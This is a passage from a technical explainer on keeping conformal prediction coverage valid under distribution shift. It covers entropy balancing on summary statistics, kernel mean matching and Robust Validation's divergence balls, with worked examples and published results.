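| Robust method of Cauchois and co-authors | 5.25 points |
| Unweighted conformal prediction | 5.36 points |

LR-QR's deviation was less than half that of ordinary weighting, and its prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods. Weighting helped a little even with high-dimensional features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the f-divergence method, which is designed for at least 90% coverage on every distribution in its robustness set. It should cover more than 90% on a milder shift, but this counts as an error in the table.

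In a second test, Joshi and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 127 covariates. They split the communities by racial share, once for each of four groups. The validation data contained the communities where the group's share was at or below the median, and the new population contained the rest. Unweighted prediction sets covered too little in two cases and too much in the other two, while LR-QR's coverage stayed closer to 90%. However, the racial share is itself a covariate, so the two populations do not overlap and the density ratio does not exist. The result is encouraging for the method, but the coverage theorem does not explain it.

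## Reweighting the validation data to match summary statistics

LR-QR needed only a few averages of the covariates to approximate the density ratio. The user can also work with such averages directly, by choosing some functions of the covariates, φ_1 to φ_k, and weighting the validation cases so that the weighted average of each function equals its average in the new data. The functions might be age, the square of age, or an indicator that is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. The weighted sample then matches the new population on those averages, but perhaps on nothing else. Cauchois and his co-authors presumably meant something like this when they suggested matching statistics of X.

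With 5,000 validation cases and a handful of averages, infinitely many sets of weights match them, including some that put nearly all the weight on a few cases. The usual choice is the set closest to equal weights, because it changes the validation sample no more than is needed to match the averages.

### Entropy balancing

Hainmueller (2012) proposed this method in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* to compare treated and untreated people after weighting the untreated group to resemble the treated one. Survey statisticians had long adjusted their samples to census totals in a similar way. Here the validation cases correspond to the untreated group and the new cases to the treated group.

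Let u_i be validation case i's share of the total weight, and let μ be the list of target averages. Entropy balancing minimises the KL divergence from equal weights,

Σ u_i ln(n u_i), subject to Σ u_i = 1 and Σ u_i φ(X_i) = μ.

To solve this, introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ_j for each statistic and another, ν, for the condition that the shares add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to u_i to zero gives

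ln(n u_i) + 1 − ν − λ·φ(X_i) = 0,

where λ·φ is short for λ_1φ_1 + … + λ_kφ_k. The weights are therefore proportional to exp(λ·φ(X_i)). To find λ, the user minimises

ln Σ exp(λ·φ(X_i)) − λ·μ.

The derivative of this function with respect to λ_j is the weighted average of φ_j minus its target, so at the minimum every weighted average equals its target. The function is convex and has one unknown per statistic, however many cases there are. A computer usually finds the minimum within seconds.

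In the running example, suppose the user matches only the mean of x, which is 0 in the validation data and 0.5 in the new data. The weights are proportional to exp(λx). Multiplying the standard normal density by exp(λx) and rescaling gives a normal density with mean λ, so λ must be 0.5. Since exp(0.5x) averages exp(0.125) under P, the weights are

ŵ(x) = exp(0.5x − 0.125).

This equals the true density ratio, even though the user knew only the new cases' mean. The two match because the logarithm of the true ratio is linear in x. If the standard deviation also differed, the logarithm would contain a term in x², and the user would have to match the average of x² as well.

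Other divergences give weights of different forms. Minimising the chi-squared divergence, for example, gives weights that are linear in the statistics. In the running example these weights are 1 + x/2, the same line as under LR-QR. They are negative below x = −2, whereas exponential weights are never negative.

Logistic regression on the same statistics also gives exponential weights, but it fits them by a different criterion, so the weighted averages generally come close to their targets without matching them exactly. Hainmueller complains that researchers repeatedly refit such models by hand until the averages look acceptable.

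### When the corrected loss is right

Matching averages can give the right answer even when the weights are far from the density ratio. Let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss at x, which is the same function under P and Q if there is only covariate shift. Write it as

ℓ(x) = a + b·φ(x) + r(x),

where r is whatever a linear function of the matched statistics cannot express. The weights ŵ average 1 and reproduce the new averages of φ, so

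E_P[ŵ(X)L] = a + b·E_Q[φ(X)] + E_P[ŵ(X)r(X)],

E_Q[L] = a + b·E_Q[φ(X)] + E_Q[r(X)].

Subtracting the second line from the first and applying the change-of-measure identity, the error of the corrected loss is

E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) r(X)].

The corrected loss is exact in large samples if either the expected loss is linear in the matched statistics, which makes r zero, or ŵ equals w. Otherwise, the error depends on how r covaries with the errors in the weights. *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) proves the equivalent result for treatment effects, even though Hainmueller's method contains no explicit model of the outcome or the weights. The paper also shows that adding a linear regression on the same statistics, as a doubly robust estimator would, leaves the estimate unchanged.

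In the running example, weights with the wrong shape still give a close estimate. With the expected loss of exp(x/2) assumed earlier, the true loss on the new cases is 1.45 and the unweighted validation loss is 1.13. The linear weights 1 + x/2 give 1.42, because exp(x/2) is roughly linear where most of the cases lie.

Suppose instead that the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to 1.3. The means already match, so entropy balancing on the mean leaves all the weights equal and the estimate stays at 1.13. The true loss rises to 1.24, because exp(x/2) is convex and a wider spread increases its average. Matching the average of x² as well would correct the error completely.

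Matching the share of patients in each group is a useful special case. In the age-band example, this gives the correct coverage of 88%, because any function of the age band is a linear combination of the band indicators. Matching only the share of patients over 50, which is 60% in both populations, leaves the estimate at 90%.

For prediction sets, ℓ(x) is the probability that the score at x is at or below the threshold. A probability cannot be exactly linear in an unbounded covariate, so matching a mean usually corrects coverage only approximately.

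### When only a published table exists

Entropy balancing needs only μ from the new population. A hospital that cannot share patient records, or a study published ten years ago, may still provide a table of averages. Medical statisticians already use such tables in matching-adjusted indirect comparison, which compares treatments from different trials by weighting the patients in one trial to resemble those in another.

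In *Risk Projection for Time-to-event Outcome*, Zheng, Zheng and Hsu (2020) apply the idea to models that predict when a person will develop a disease. Their model multiplies a baseline risk by a multiplier that depends on the person's risk factors. They assume the multipliers carry over to the new population but the baseline may not, so they choose the baseline that makes the average predicted survival equal the published survival rate. That average depends on the new population's mix of risk factors, which they approximate by weighting the original participants to match published means. Their weights maximise Σ ln u_i, a criterion called empirical likelihood, instead of minimising the KL divergence.

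The simulations used records for 1,000 people, with one yes-or-no risk factor and one continuous one, and averages from a new population of 100,000. When the mix of risk factors differed between the populations, the unweighted estimate of the baseline was off by up to 73%, although the true baseline was the same in both. The bias shrank as the weights matched more averages. It was at most 3% when they matched the share of people with the yes-or-no factor, and the mean and mean square of the continuous factor separately for people with and without that factor. This test favoured reweighting because the simulated populations differed in exactly those respects.

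Published averages are estimates, and a table based on 200 patients is much less precise than one based on 100,000. Zheng and colleagues include this imprecision in their standard errors. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) also accounts for it, and lets the user replace the exponential weights with another model of the density ratio and test whether that model fits. Entropy balancing does not allow this test because it has one parameter per statistic, so it matches the averages whether or not the exponential form is right.

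*Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (Morikawa, Komukai and Hattori, 2025) has the opposite aim. It estimates the average outcome in a study's own population, using averages from elsewhere to make the estimate more precise. The procedure compares the estimated error with and without the outside data, and uses only the study's own data if the outside data introduce a lasting bias. It can detect this bias because the study has outcomes for the population of interest. Someone predicting the loss on unlabelled new cases has no outcomes for those cases, so they can't check for bias this way or fall back on those cases alone.

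### Predicting how a clinical model will do at another hospital

El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, use entropy balancing for nearly the same task. They take a clinical model and labelled patients from one source, weight the patients to match another source's published summary statistics, and compute the model's AUC on the weighted patients. The AUC measures how well the model separates patients with the outcome from those without it.

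They began with simulated data containing ten features, 5,000 patients and a yes-or-no outcome. The AUC was about 0.84 at the original source and 0.73 at the new one. They matched the mean and variance of each feature but not the correlations between features. When the correlations changed little, the estimated AUC was off by 0.011 on average. The error rose to 0.019 for a medium change in the correlations and to 0.043 for a large one, which is less than half the AUC gap of about 0.11 between the two sources. With the large change, the weights had a KL divergence of 4.04 from equal weights, so they were as concentrated as equal weights on 88 patients and none on the rest.

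Next they used UK primary care records to predict surgery or death within three years in patients with ulcerative colitis. They trained the model on patients over 34 and estimated its AUC for younger ones, then trained it on patients up to 64 and estimated its AUC for older ones. They also trained it on patients in England and estimated its AUC for those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The estimates were mostly close to the actual AUC and much closer than the unadjusted AUC.

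The hardest test involved stroke risk scores for women with an irregular heartbeat. El-Hay and Yanover had access only to published tables from the other databases, and their British records defined some conditions differently. For one score, ATRIA, the estimate's confidence interval overlapped the actual AUC in three of six databases, and in two of the others the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British figure was.

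These results do not apply directly to a user who has only new covariates. The tables listed features separately for patients with and without the outcome, so the weights could also reflect some changes in the relation between features and outcome. The simulations included such a change, which matching the overall averages of the covariates could not have corrected.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, tested the method on five large American databases, using models that predict five outcomes in patients treated for depression. One set of models used only age and sex, and the other added 84 items of medical history. In each case they matched the features that the model used. For most of the larger models, the estimated AUC was closer than the original database's AUC to the true AUC in the new database.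 For the models with only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes less accurate than the original AUC. In some of those cases, the method had given no estimate for the larger model because the two databases did not seem to overlap, a problem that matching on age and sex had not revealed.

Estimates of the Brier score were very accurate for both sets of models. El-Hay and colleagues call this intriguing and leave it for future work. A likely explanation is that the outcomes were rare, affecting between 0.3% and 4.6% of patients. When an outcome is rare, the Brier score of any reasonable model is close to the outcome rate. The weights probably reproduced that rate because the tables were split by outcome, and matching a statistic that nearly determines the loss makes the estimate of the loss accurate.

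### Kernel mean matching

If the user has the new cases themselves and not just a table, they can match far more than a handful of averages. The MMD, for instance, is a distance based on infinitely many averages. Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, chooses the weights that make this distance as small as possible. With new cases Z_1 to Z_m, it minimises

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j k(X_i, X_j) − (2/(nm)) Σ_i Σ_j w_i k(X_i, Z_j),

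subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight close to 1. The first term discourages putting large weights on validation cases that resemble each other, and the second rewards weight on validation cases that resemble the new ones.

Reweighting a finite sample generally cannot match infinitely many averages exactly, so some mismatch remains. If the expected loss is in the kernel's function class and has size C there, the mismatch changes the estimated loss by at most C × MMD. This condition replaces the requirement that the loss be linear in a few chosen statistics. With a Gaussian kernel, C is small for smooth functions and large for functions that change abruptly.

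The limit B keeps any single case from dominating. Kernel mean matching applies this limit while computing all the weights, whereas clipping limits classifier weights only after they have been computed.

### KMM-CP

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, use these weights in conformal prediction. They compute the weights from the covariates, and then take the weighted 90% quantile of the validation scores as the threshold. Suppose that, for every threshold, a function of size at most C in the kernel's class approximates local coverage to within ε. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the validation outcomes,

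|coverage under Q − (1 − α)| ≤ C × MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √ESS.

The first term is the mismatch that remains after weighting, and the last is the random error due to uneven weights. Raising the limit B can reduce the mismatch but can also lower the effective sample size.

The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee at ordinary sample sizes. In the running example, the effective sample size is 3,894 and, with δ at 5%, the last term is 0.10. Even with a perfect match, the bound therefore only ensures coverage of at least 80%, while the actual standard deviation of coverage is about 0.6 points. Reducing the last term to 0.01 would require an effective sample size of about 390,000.

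If some new cases have no counterpart among the validation cases, no bounded weights will match them. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore offer a selective version that makes no predictions for such cases. It gives each new case j a number a_j between 0 and 1, and chooses these numbers together with the weights to minimise the MMD between the weighted validation cases and the new cases weighted by a_j. The average of the a_j must be at least τ, the share of new cases the user wants to keep. Most of the a_j end up near 0 or 1. The method drops the cases with low a_j and runs ordinary kernel mean matching on the rest. Since the selection uses only covariates, it does not change the distribution of Y given X, but any coverage claim applies only to the remaining cases.

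The researchers tested both versions on five drug discovery tasks. For each task, the new cases were the 15% of molecules whose chemical structure was furthest from the average, and the covariates were 64 numbers from the last hidden layer of the prediction model. The table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90%.

| Task | Unweighted | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
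|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to DNA (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Entry into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Kernel mean matching beat the classifier weights on four of the five tasks. On the HIV task, classifier weights made coverage worse than no weighting, while kernel mean matching halved the coverage gap. The selective version looks even better, but it was scored on only the half or so of the new molecules that it kept, presumably the easier ones, while the other methods were scored on all of them. Scoring every method on the retained molecules would show how much of the improvement comes from better weights. A chemist choosing which compounds to test next may accept a method that declines half the cases, but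 a hospital would need someone to handle them.

With matching, coverage on the brain-entry task was still off by 32 points, or 21 after selection. The validation set had only 305 molecules, and the 64 numbers may also have left out something that affects the outcome. If so, no weighting based on them could have restored coverage.

### When matching fails

No weights can produce an average outside the range of the validation data. With several statistics, it may be possible to match each one separately but not all of them together. Suppose a published table reports that 30% of patients have diabetes and 35% take insulin. If every patient in the validation data who takes insulin also has diabetes, no weights can reproduce both figures. In general, the target must lie in the convex hull of the validation cases' statistics, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

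The effective sample size becomes very small as the target approaches the edge of the hull, before matching becomes impossible. In the running example, a shift of 2 standard deviations instead of 0.5 would reduce it from 3,894 to 92. For a shift of 3, the large-sample formula gives an effective sample size below one, although an exact match is still possible because the largest value in the sample is typically about 3.7.

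If no weights match the summary statistics exactly, El-Hay and Yanover minimise the mismatch plus a small multiple of the divergence. This method returns weights even when the match is poor, so the user has to check the remaining mismatch. El-Hay and colleagues reject the result if any standardised mean difference exceeds 0.1 after weighting.

A successful match does not prove that the populations overlap. If the validation patients are between 40 and 60 years old and the new patients are either 20 or 80 in equal numbers, the mean age of 50 is easy to match. Comparing standard deviations reveals the problem, because the standard deviation is 30 in the new population and cannot exceed 10 among the validation patients, however they are weighted.

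Adding statistics makes such failures easier to notice, but it reduces the effective sample size even when nothing has shifted, because the weights also adjust for random differences between the samples. Suppose a user matches the means of 100 unrelated covariates to a table based on 100 patients. Each mean differs from the validation mean by about 0.1 standard deviations by chance, and matching them all reduces the effective sample size from 5,000 to about 1,800. With a table based on 1,000 patients, it would still be about 4,400.

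Matching too few statistics, or the wrong ones, can be worse than not weighting. Suppose age and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.6 in the validation data, and the new patients are half a standard deviation older but have the same distribution of blood pressure, perhaps because more of them take medication. Matching age alone gives more weight to older patients and raises the weighted average of blood pressure by 0.3 standard deviations. If the model's loss depends only on blood pressure, this weighting makes a correct estimate of the loss wrong. Something similar may explain why matching age and sex sometimes made El-Hay and colleagues' estimates less accurate.

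### Choosing the statistics

To judge which statistics matter, the user can regress the loss on candidate statistics in the labelled validation cases and keep those that help predict it. For prediction sets, the user can instead predict whether a case's score exceeds the threshold. To avoid overfitting, it is best to choose the statistics on one part of the validation set and apply the weights to another.

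Matching only the covariates that affect the loss can preserve most of the effective sample size. Suppose 20 independent covariates each shift by half a standard deviation, but the loss depends on only one of them. Weighting by the full density ratio leaves an effective sample size of 34. Matching the mean of the one relevant covariate leaves 3,894 and is just as accurate on average. This is the best argument for matching summary statistics in high dimensions, but it depends on the user identifying the right covariate.

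If the new cases themselves are available, a model ĥ(x) of the expected loss is a good statistic to match. Once the weighted average of ĥ over the validation cases equals its average over the new cases, the two averages cancel in the doubly robust formula, so the weighted loss is the doubly robust estimate. Matching this one statistic therefore protects the estimate against errors in either ĥ or the weights.

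Another option is to match the means of features learned by a neural network. *Double Robust Representation Learning for Counterfactual Prediction* (2020) does this, and shows that it works if either the average outcome or the log-odds of belonging to the target group is linear in the features. The last layer of a prediction network typically satisfies the first condition approximately, since the network computes its prediction from a linear combination of those features. But a user checking a model needs features that predict its loss. A feature that predicts a tumour's size may be little help in predicting when the model misjudges it, so the regression on validation losses is still worth running.

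A published table limits which statistics can be matched. Standard deviations are worth using along with means, because the variance plus the square of the mean gives the average of x², which the weights can also match. Subgroup figures help too, as they did in the simulations by Zheng and colleagues. A few statistics are worth holding back to compare after weighting. In the blood pressure example, this check would show a difference of 0.3 standard deviations that was not there before weighting. Even if every available statistic agrees, entropy balancing has picked only one of the many distributions that share those averages, and a cautious user may want a guarantee that covers the others.

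## Setting a robustness set from the validation data alone

*Robust Validation* offers a coverage guarantee without using any new cases. It raises the threshold until the prediction sets reach their target coverage on every distribution in an f-divergence ball, and it chooses the ball's radius by searching the validation data. The paper proves the guarantee for a given radius, but calls its method for choosing the radius "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

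### The worst case over a ball is an ordinary quantile

Coverage depends only on whether a case's score is at or below the threshold, so for a fixed threshold each case is either covered or missed. This makes it easier to find the worst distribution in the ball, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions of X and Y.

Let β be the coverage under P and z the coverage under some other distribution Q. The divergence between the two-outcome distributions is

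β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

This is at most D_f(Q‖P) by the data processing inequality. If Q lies in the ball, the expression is at most ρ, which rules out very low values of z. Any z that satisfies this bound is attainable. The Q with density ratio z/β on every covered case and (1 − z)/(1 − β) on every missed case has coverage z, and its divergence from P is exactly the expression above.

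The worst-case coverage, g(β), is therefore the smallest z for which the expression is at most ρ. It depends on β, ρ and f, but not on the model or the number of covariates. A user who wants worst-case coverage of 90% can find the smallest β with g(β) ≥ 90% and use the β-quantile of the validation scores as the threshold. Since g never decreases as β rises, binary search can find this β for any f-divergence.

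For the chi-squared divergence there is a formula. With f(t) = (t − 1)², the two terms add up to (z − β)²/(β(1 − β)). Setting this equal to ρ gives

g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The earlier figure of 74% for the age-band example came from this formula, with β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3.

Suppose ρ = 0.01. Solving g(β) = 0.9 gives β = 0.926, so the user needs the 92.6% quantile. The worst distribution in the ball makes missed cases 35% more common and covered cases 3% less common, which raises the share of missed cases from 7.4% to 10%.

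The March 2023 preprint of *Robust Validation* prints the formula with 2ρ in place of ρ. That version is right for f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which the paper uses elsewhere, but not for the f printed beside it. Using it with ρ = 0.01 gives the 93.5% quantile, which is safe but makes the prediction sets wider than necessary.

The table shows how much a larger radius widens the prediction interval in the running example. We again assume normal errors with standard deviation exp(x/4). The threshold is half the width of the interval.

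| Radius ρ | Quantile needed for 90% coverage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 1.91 |
| 0.05 | 94.9% | 2.12 |
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 2.27 |
| 0.3 | 97.9% | 2.61 |

A radius of 0.3 makes the intervals about 50% wider. A given increase in ρ widens them most when ρ is near zero, because for small ρ the extra margin grows roughly with the square root of ρ.

Total variation distance gives an even simpler rule, which is to add the distance to the target. If the target is 90% and the distance is at most 0.02, the 92% quantile is enough.

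### The coverage theorem

In practice the user has n validation scores instead of the full distribution P. Write g_ρ for the function g at radius ρ, and g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α) for the quantile level that gives worst-case coverage of 1 − α. Let ρ* be the true divergence between the new scores and the validation scores. If the validation scores are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is independent of them, *Robust Validation* proves that

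coverage under Q ≥ g_ρ*(⌈n g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1)),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 5,000 cases and ρ = 0.01, the threshold is the 4,631st smallest score. If ρ* is at most 0.01, coverage is at least 89.98%. Using the 4,632nd score instead brings the guarantee up to the full 90%.

The theorem also applies if the user underestimates the shift, because ρ* can be larger than ρ. The guarantee then weakens gradually. With the same threshold, coverage is at least 86.7% if the true divergence is 0.05, and at least 78.7% if it is 0.284, the chi-squared divergence of the covariates in the running example. With the assumed errors, actual coverage in that example is 89%, because the shift is much less harmful than the worst one of its size.

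Only the divergence between the score distributions matters. It can't exceed the divergence between the joint distributions of X and Y, so a ball of radius ρ protects against every joint shift up to that size, including conditional shift. This is the main advantage over weighting, which assumes the relation between X and Y stays the same. Cauchois and his co-authors cite an argument by the statistician Michael Jordan that pure covariate shifts are no more plausible than other kinds, especially when unrecorded factors affect the outcome.

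### Choosing the radius by searching for badly covered regions

To choose ρ, the paper starts by supposing that the validation data are a mixture of distinct groups and that the prediction sets cover at least 90% of outcomes in each group. Coverage in any other mixture of the same groups is an average of the group coverages, so it is at least 90%. In the age-band example, a threshold high enough for the patients over 70 would protect against any change in the age mix.

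Usually nobody has a list of the groups that matter, so the method searches regions of the covariates for them. The main example of a region is a slab, the set of cases for which a ≤ v·x ≤ b. The direction v is a list of coefficients that combines the covariates x into one number. If v picks out age alone, the cases aged 60 to 70 form a slab. The user also chooses δ, the smallest share of validation cases a region may contain, because coverage measured on very few cases is mostly noise.

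With many covariates, finding the worst slab over all directions takes too much computation, but for one direction it is quick. The computer sorts the cases by v·x, and each slab is then an unbroken run in the sorted list. The first algorithm therefore samples directions:

1. Draw k directions at random, from a distribution that represents plausible future shifts.
2. For each direction, find the lowest threshold at which every slab with at least a share δ of the cases has 90% coverage.
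3. Take the lowest threshold that is high enough for a chosen share of the directions, such as 95%.
4. Find the largest ρ whose worst-case threshold does not exceed this one.

If all the scores are different, converting the threshold to a radius and back leaves the prediction sets unchanged. So the search in effect chooses the threshold, and the radius describes what other shifts that threshold can withstand.

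The running example has only one direction, and the errors grow with x, so the worst region is the one with the highest values of x. If δ is 10%, that region is the top tenth of cases, where the ordinary threshold covers only 74% of outcomes. Covering 90% there requires a threshold of 2.57, the 97.7% quantile of all the scores, which corresponds to a radius of 0.27. If δ is 50%, the threshold is 2.04 and the radius is only 0.03. On the new cases, the threshold of 2.57 gives 96% coverage and the threshold of 2.04 gives 91%.

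The user of the algorithm still has to judge how cautious to be, but does so by choosing δ instead of ρ. In this example, reducing δ from a half to a tenth makes the radius nine times as large. Still, δ is easier to think about. A hospital manager can probably say whether the model should work for any tenth of the patients, but would not know what chi-squared divergence to allow.

The paper proves that, with enough cases and sampled directions, the sets reach the target coverage on nearly all slabs of the required size, in nearly the chosen share of directions. The possible shortfall in coverage shrinks roughly as √(d/(δn)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of covariates.

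At realistic sample sizes, searching for the worst region also picks up noise. Suppose true coverage is 90% everywhere, and a user divides 5,000 cases into ten slabs of 500. Coverage in each slab varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the worst of the ten will typically be about two points below target. Correcting this apparent shortfall would require a radius of about 0.005, even though the model has no weak region. The algorithm examines many more than ten slabs, so the effect is stronger.

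Random directions have the opposite problem when there are many covariates, because they tend to miss the direction that affects the errors. Suppose the covariate in the running example is one of 100 independent covariates, and the other 99 have no effect on the errors. A random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with the relevant covariate. Among the top tenth of cases in that direction, the relevant covariate is only about 0.18 standard deviations above average, and coverage is about one point lower than usual, compared with 16 points lower in the top tenth of the relevant covariate itself.

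### Choosing the radius by finding one bad direction

The second algorithm looks for the harmful direction directly:

1. Split the validation cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, regress the scores on the covariates. The fitted coefficients give the direction in which scores rise fastest.
3. On the second part, find the lowest threshold at which every sufficiently large region in that direction has 90% coverage.
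4. Convert this threshold to a radius, as before.

Splitting the data keeps chance patterns in the first part from affecting the coverage measured in the second. This algorithm is also faster because it fits one regression instead of searching over many directions.

For the method to be consistent, meaning that worst-region coverage approaches the target as the sample grows, a single direction must be the worst one at every threshold. That is, for any score level and any percentile, the chance that a case's score exceeds the level and its position along this direction exceeds the percentile must be at least as high as for any other direction. The paper shows that this is true if Y equals a function of X plus noise whose spread grows along one direction, and the score is the absolute or squared error.

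The regression must also find that direction. Least squares finds it if the covariates have a rotationally symmetric distribution after a linear rescaling, as normal covariates do, and the scores are correlated with them. The score function must also converge as the sample grows, and the scores and the covariates' values along the worst direction must have continuous distributions. Cauchois and his co-authors acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

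Regression coefficients can miss groups on which a model does badly. Suppose a model does badly on very young and very old patients and well on everyone in between. If the pattern is symmetric, the scores have no linear relation to age, and the regression coefficient is zero apart from noise. With several covariates, the algorithm would then pick a direction more or less at random. It can also miss a second weak group that lies in a different direction from the first.

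A more flexible version replaces the linear regression with a kernel method. It compares pairs of cases and learns, for each x, the probability that a case at x has a higher score than a random other case. This probability measures difficulty, and the regions to check are the sets of cases above a given difficulty. Under suitable conditions the estimate converges to the true difficulty, so the method could reveal the trouble at both ends of the age range. In experiments with high-dimensional data, however, the researchers used only linear directions, fitted by least squares or by a support vector machine (a classifier that here separates high scores from low ones).

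### Finding which covariates coverage depends on

*Robust Validation* also describes a diagnostic that shows how far coverage could fall if only some of the covariates changed. The user picks one or more covariates and a limit R on their density ratio, and assumes that the distribution of the score given those covariates stays the same. The worst permitted shift multiplies by R the weight of the 1/R of the validation population least likely to be covered, and gives the rest no weight. Worst-case coverage is therefore the average coverage within that 1/R.

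In the age-band example with R = 2, the worst half consists of all patients over 70, who are 20% of the population, and enough patients between 50 and 70 to make up the remaining 30%. Their average coverage is (0.2 × 80% + 0.3 × 90%)/0.5 = 86%. The actual new population also has a largest density ratio of 2, and its coverage is 88%.

With continuous covariates, the user must estimate the probability of a miss at each x. Errors in this estimate would carry over into the result, so the paper adds a correction similar to the one in a doubly robust estimate. In effect, the user ranks held-out cases by their estimated probability of a miss and counts the actual misses in the top 1/R. A large pool of unlabelled validation covariates helps to set the cut-off. The error in the final estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled cases, even if the estimated miss probabilities converge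 more slowly.

This diagnostic can show which covariates to watch, but it does not produce a radius. If doubling the weight of any age group lowers coverage by four points and doubling the weight of any income group hardly lowers it, a change in the patients' ages deserves more attention than a change in their incomes.

### Tests on tilted and newly collected data

To show why ordinary validation is too optimistic, the researchers used nine public regression datasets from the UCI repository. They split each dataset at random into equal training, validation and test parts, fitted a random forest and built 95% intervals, and repeated this 50 times. They reweighted the test cases by an exponential tilt along the first principal component. Even small tilts often reduced coverage below 95%, sometimes far below. The experiment is a useful warning, although the researchers chose both the direction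 and the form of the shift.

New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, provide a more realistic example of shift. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected the new images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Published models still lost 3% to 15% accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and more than 11% on the new ImageNet images. Nobody designed these shifts, and they may not be pure covariate shifts.

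The two-outcome formula gives a minimum size for such a shift, because a model's answer is also either right or wrong. If accuracy falls from β to z, the chi-squared divergence between the old and new data is at least (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)). Since β(1 − β) is at most 0.25, a fall of 11 percentage points implies a divergence of at least 0.11²/0.25 = 0.048, whatever the original accuracy was.

So even a careful attempt to repeat the original ImageNet collection produced a shift at least four times the radius of 0.01 used above. A user who picks a small radius because the new data come from "the same source" may greatly underestimate the shift.

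Both new test sets were attempts to copy the original data, so the shift is probably milder than when a model is moved to another country or used five years later. In the RxRx1 comparison described earlier, the robust method's coverage differed from the target by about five points on average, whether above or below it.

### Lévy–Prokhorov sets

An f-divergence ball contains only distributions that have a density ratio with respect to P. If a camera adds a little noise to every image, the new images may have no exact counterpart among the old ones, and the divergence between the two sets is then infinite. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, regard this as a key limitation. It is less serious for *Robust Validation*, which needs a finite divergence only between the scores, because noisy and clean images can easily have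 overlapping scores. But a small change in every score can still produce a large f-divergence, for instance if the scores are tightly clustered.

The alternative set has two parameters, a distance ε and a share r. It contains every distribution that can be produced from P by moving each case by at most ε and then moving at most a share r of the cases anywhere. The first move represents small changes to every case, such as sensor noise, and the second represents large changes to a few, such as wrong labels. With ε = 0, the set is a total variation ball.

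Aolaritei and colleagues show that the worst-case threshold is again easy to compute when the set describes changes in the scores. It is

(1 − α + r)-quantile of the validation scores, plus ε.

The worst distribution raises every score by ε, which adds ε to the threshold. It also moves a share r of the cases from just below the threshold to above it, so the user has to raise the quantile level by r. With r = 2% and ε = 0.1 in the running example, the user takes the 92% quantile, 1.87, and adds 0.1 to get 1.97, which happens to be the threshold that the actual shift requires. If r is as large as α, the moved cases could all have arbitrarily high scores, and no finite threshold is safe.

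With n validation cases, coverage for every distribution in the set is at least ⌈n(1 − α + r)⌉/(n + 1) − r, or 89.98% in this example. The user can also start from a set of changes in the data and convert it to changes in the scores. If the score changes by at most K per unit of change in the data, a change of ε in the data changes the score by at most Kε.

The researchers compared this method with the chi-squared ball on MNIST and ImageNet, with a coverage target of 90%. They added random noise to every pixel of the test images and changed 1% to 5% of the labels to a neighbouring class. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while both robust methods stayed at or above the target. This method's prediction sets were about as large as those from the chi-squared ball on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST.

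Their main criticism of the chi-squared ball is that coverage is very sensitive to ρ, which made it hard to find a radius that was large enough but not too large. Part of the reason is that, in the formula for g, the quantile level rises with the square root of ρ when ρ is near zero. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 moves the level from 90% to 92.6%. The highest scores are also spread out, so a small change in the level can change the size of the sets a lot.

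However, this comparison does not test the two algorithms for choosing ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues considered the algorithms complex to compute and their assumptions restrictive, so they tuned ρ by hand for each simulated shift. Their own method had several advantages. They set r to the known share of wrong labels, and the simulated shifts consisted of exactly the two kinds of change that the set describes. They used K = 2, which they had found to work on all their data, because an estimated K gave a very loose bound. A user who does not know how the new data have changed would have to guess both parameters.

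This was the situation in their third experiment, which used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The task is to assign each animal to one of 182 classes, and the new photographs came from cameras in different places. The researchers tried many combinations of ε and r and measured coverage on the new photographs, for which they had labels. Among the combinations that gave 90% coverage, the smallest prediction sets contained about seven classes. This shows that these robustness sets can represent a natural shift, but finding the right combination required labels that a user normally lacks. Choosing ε and r automatically remains an open problem, much like choosing ρ.

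### Does variation in the validation data predict future shifts?

Both algorithms rely on two assumptions. The first is that differences in performance within the current data indicate how much performance may vary later. The second is that there is no reason to expect future data to shift less than the validation data already vary. The second assumption is reasonable, but it only supports a minimum level of caution, because future data could shift more.

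The mixture argument is convincing when the new cases belong to groups that the validation data contain. It fails for a new scanner, a new disease variant, or women in the case of the heart-failure dataset, which contained only men. Coverage in the existing groups gives little information about such cases.

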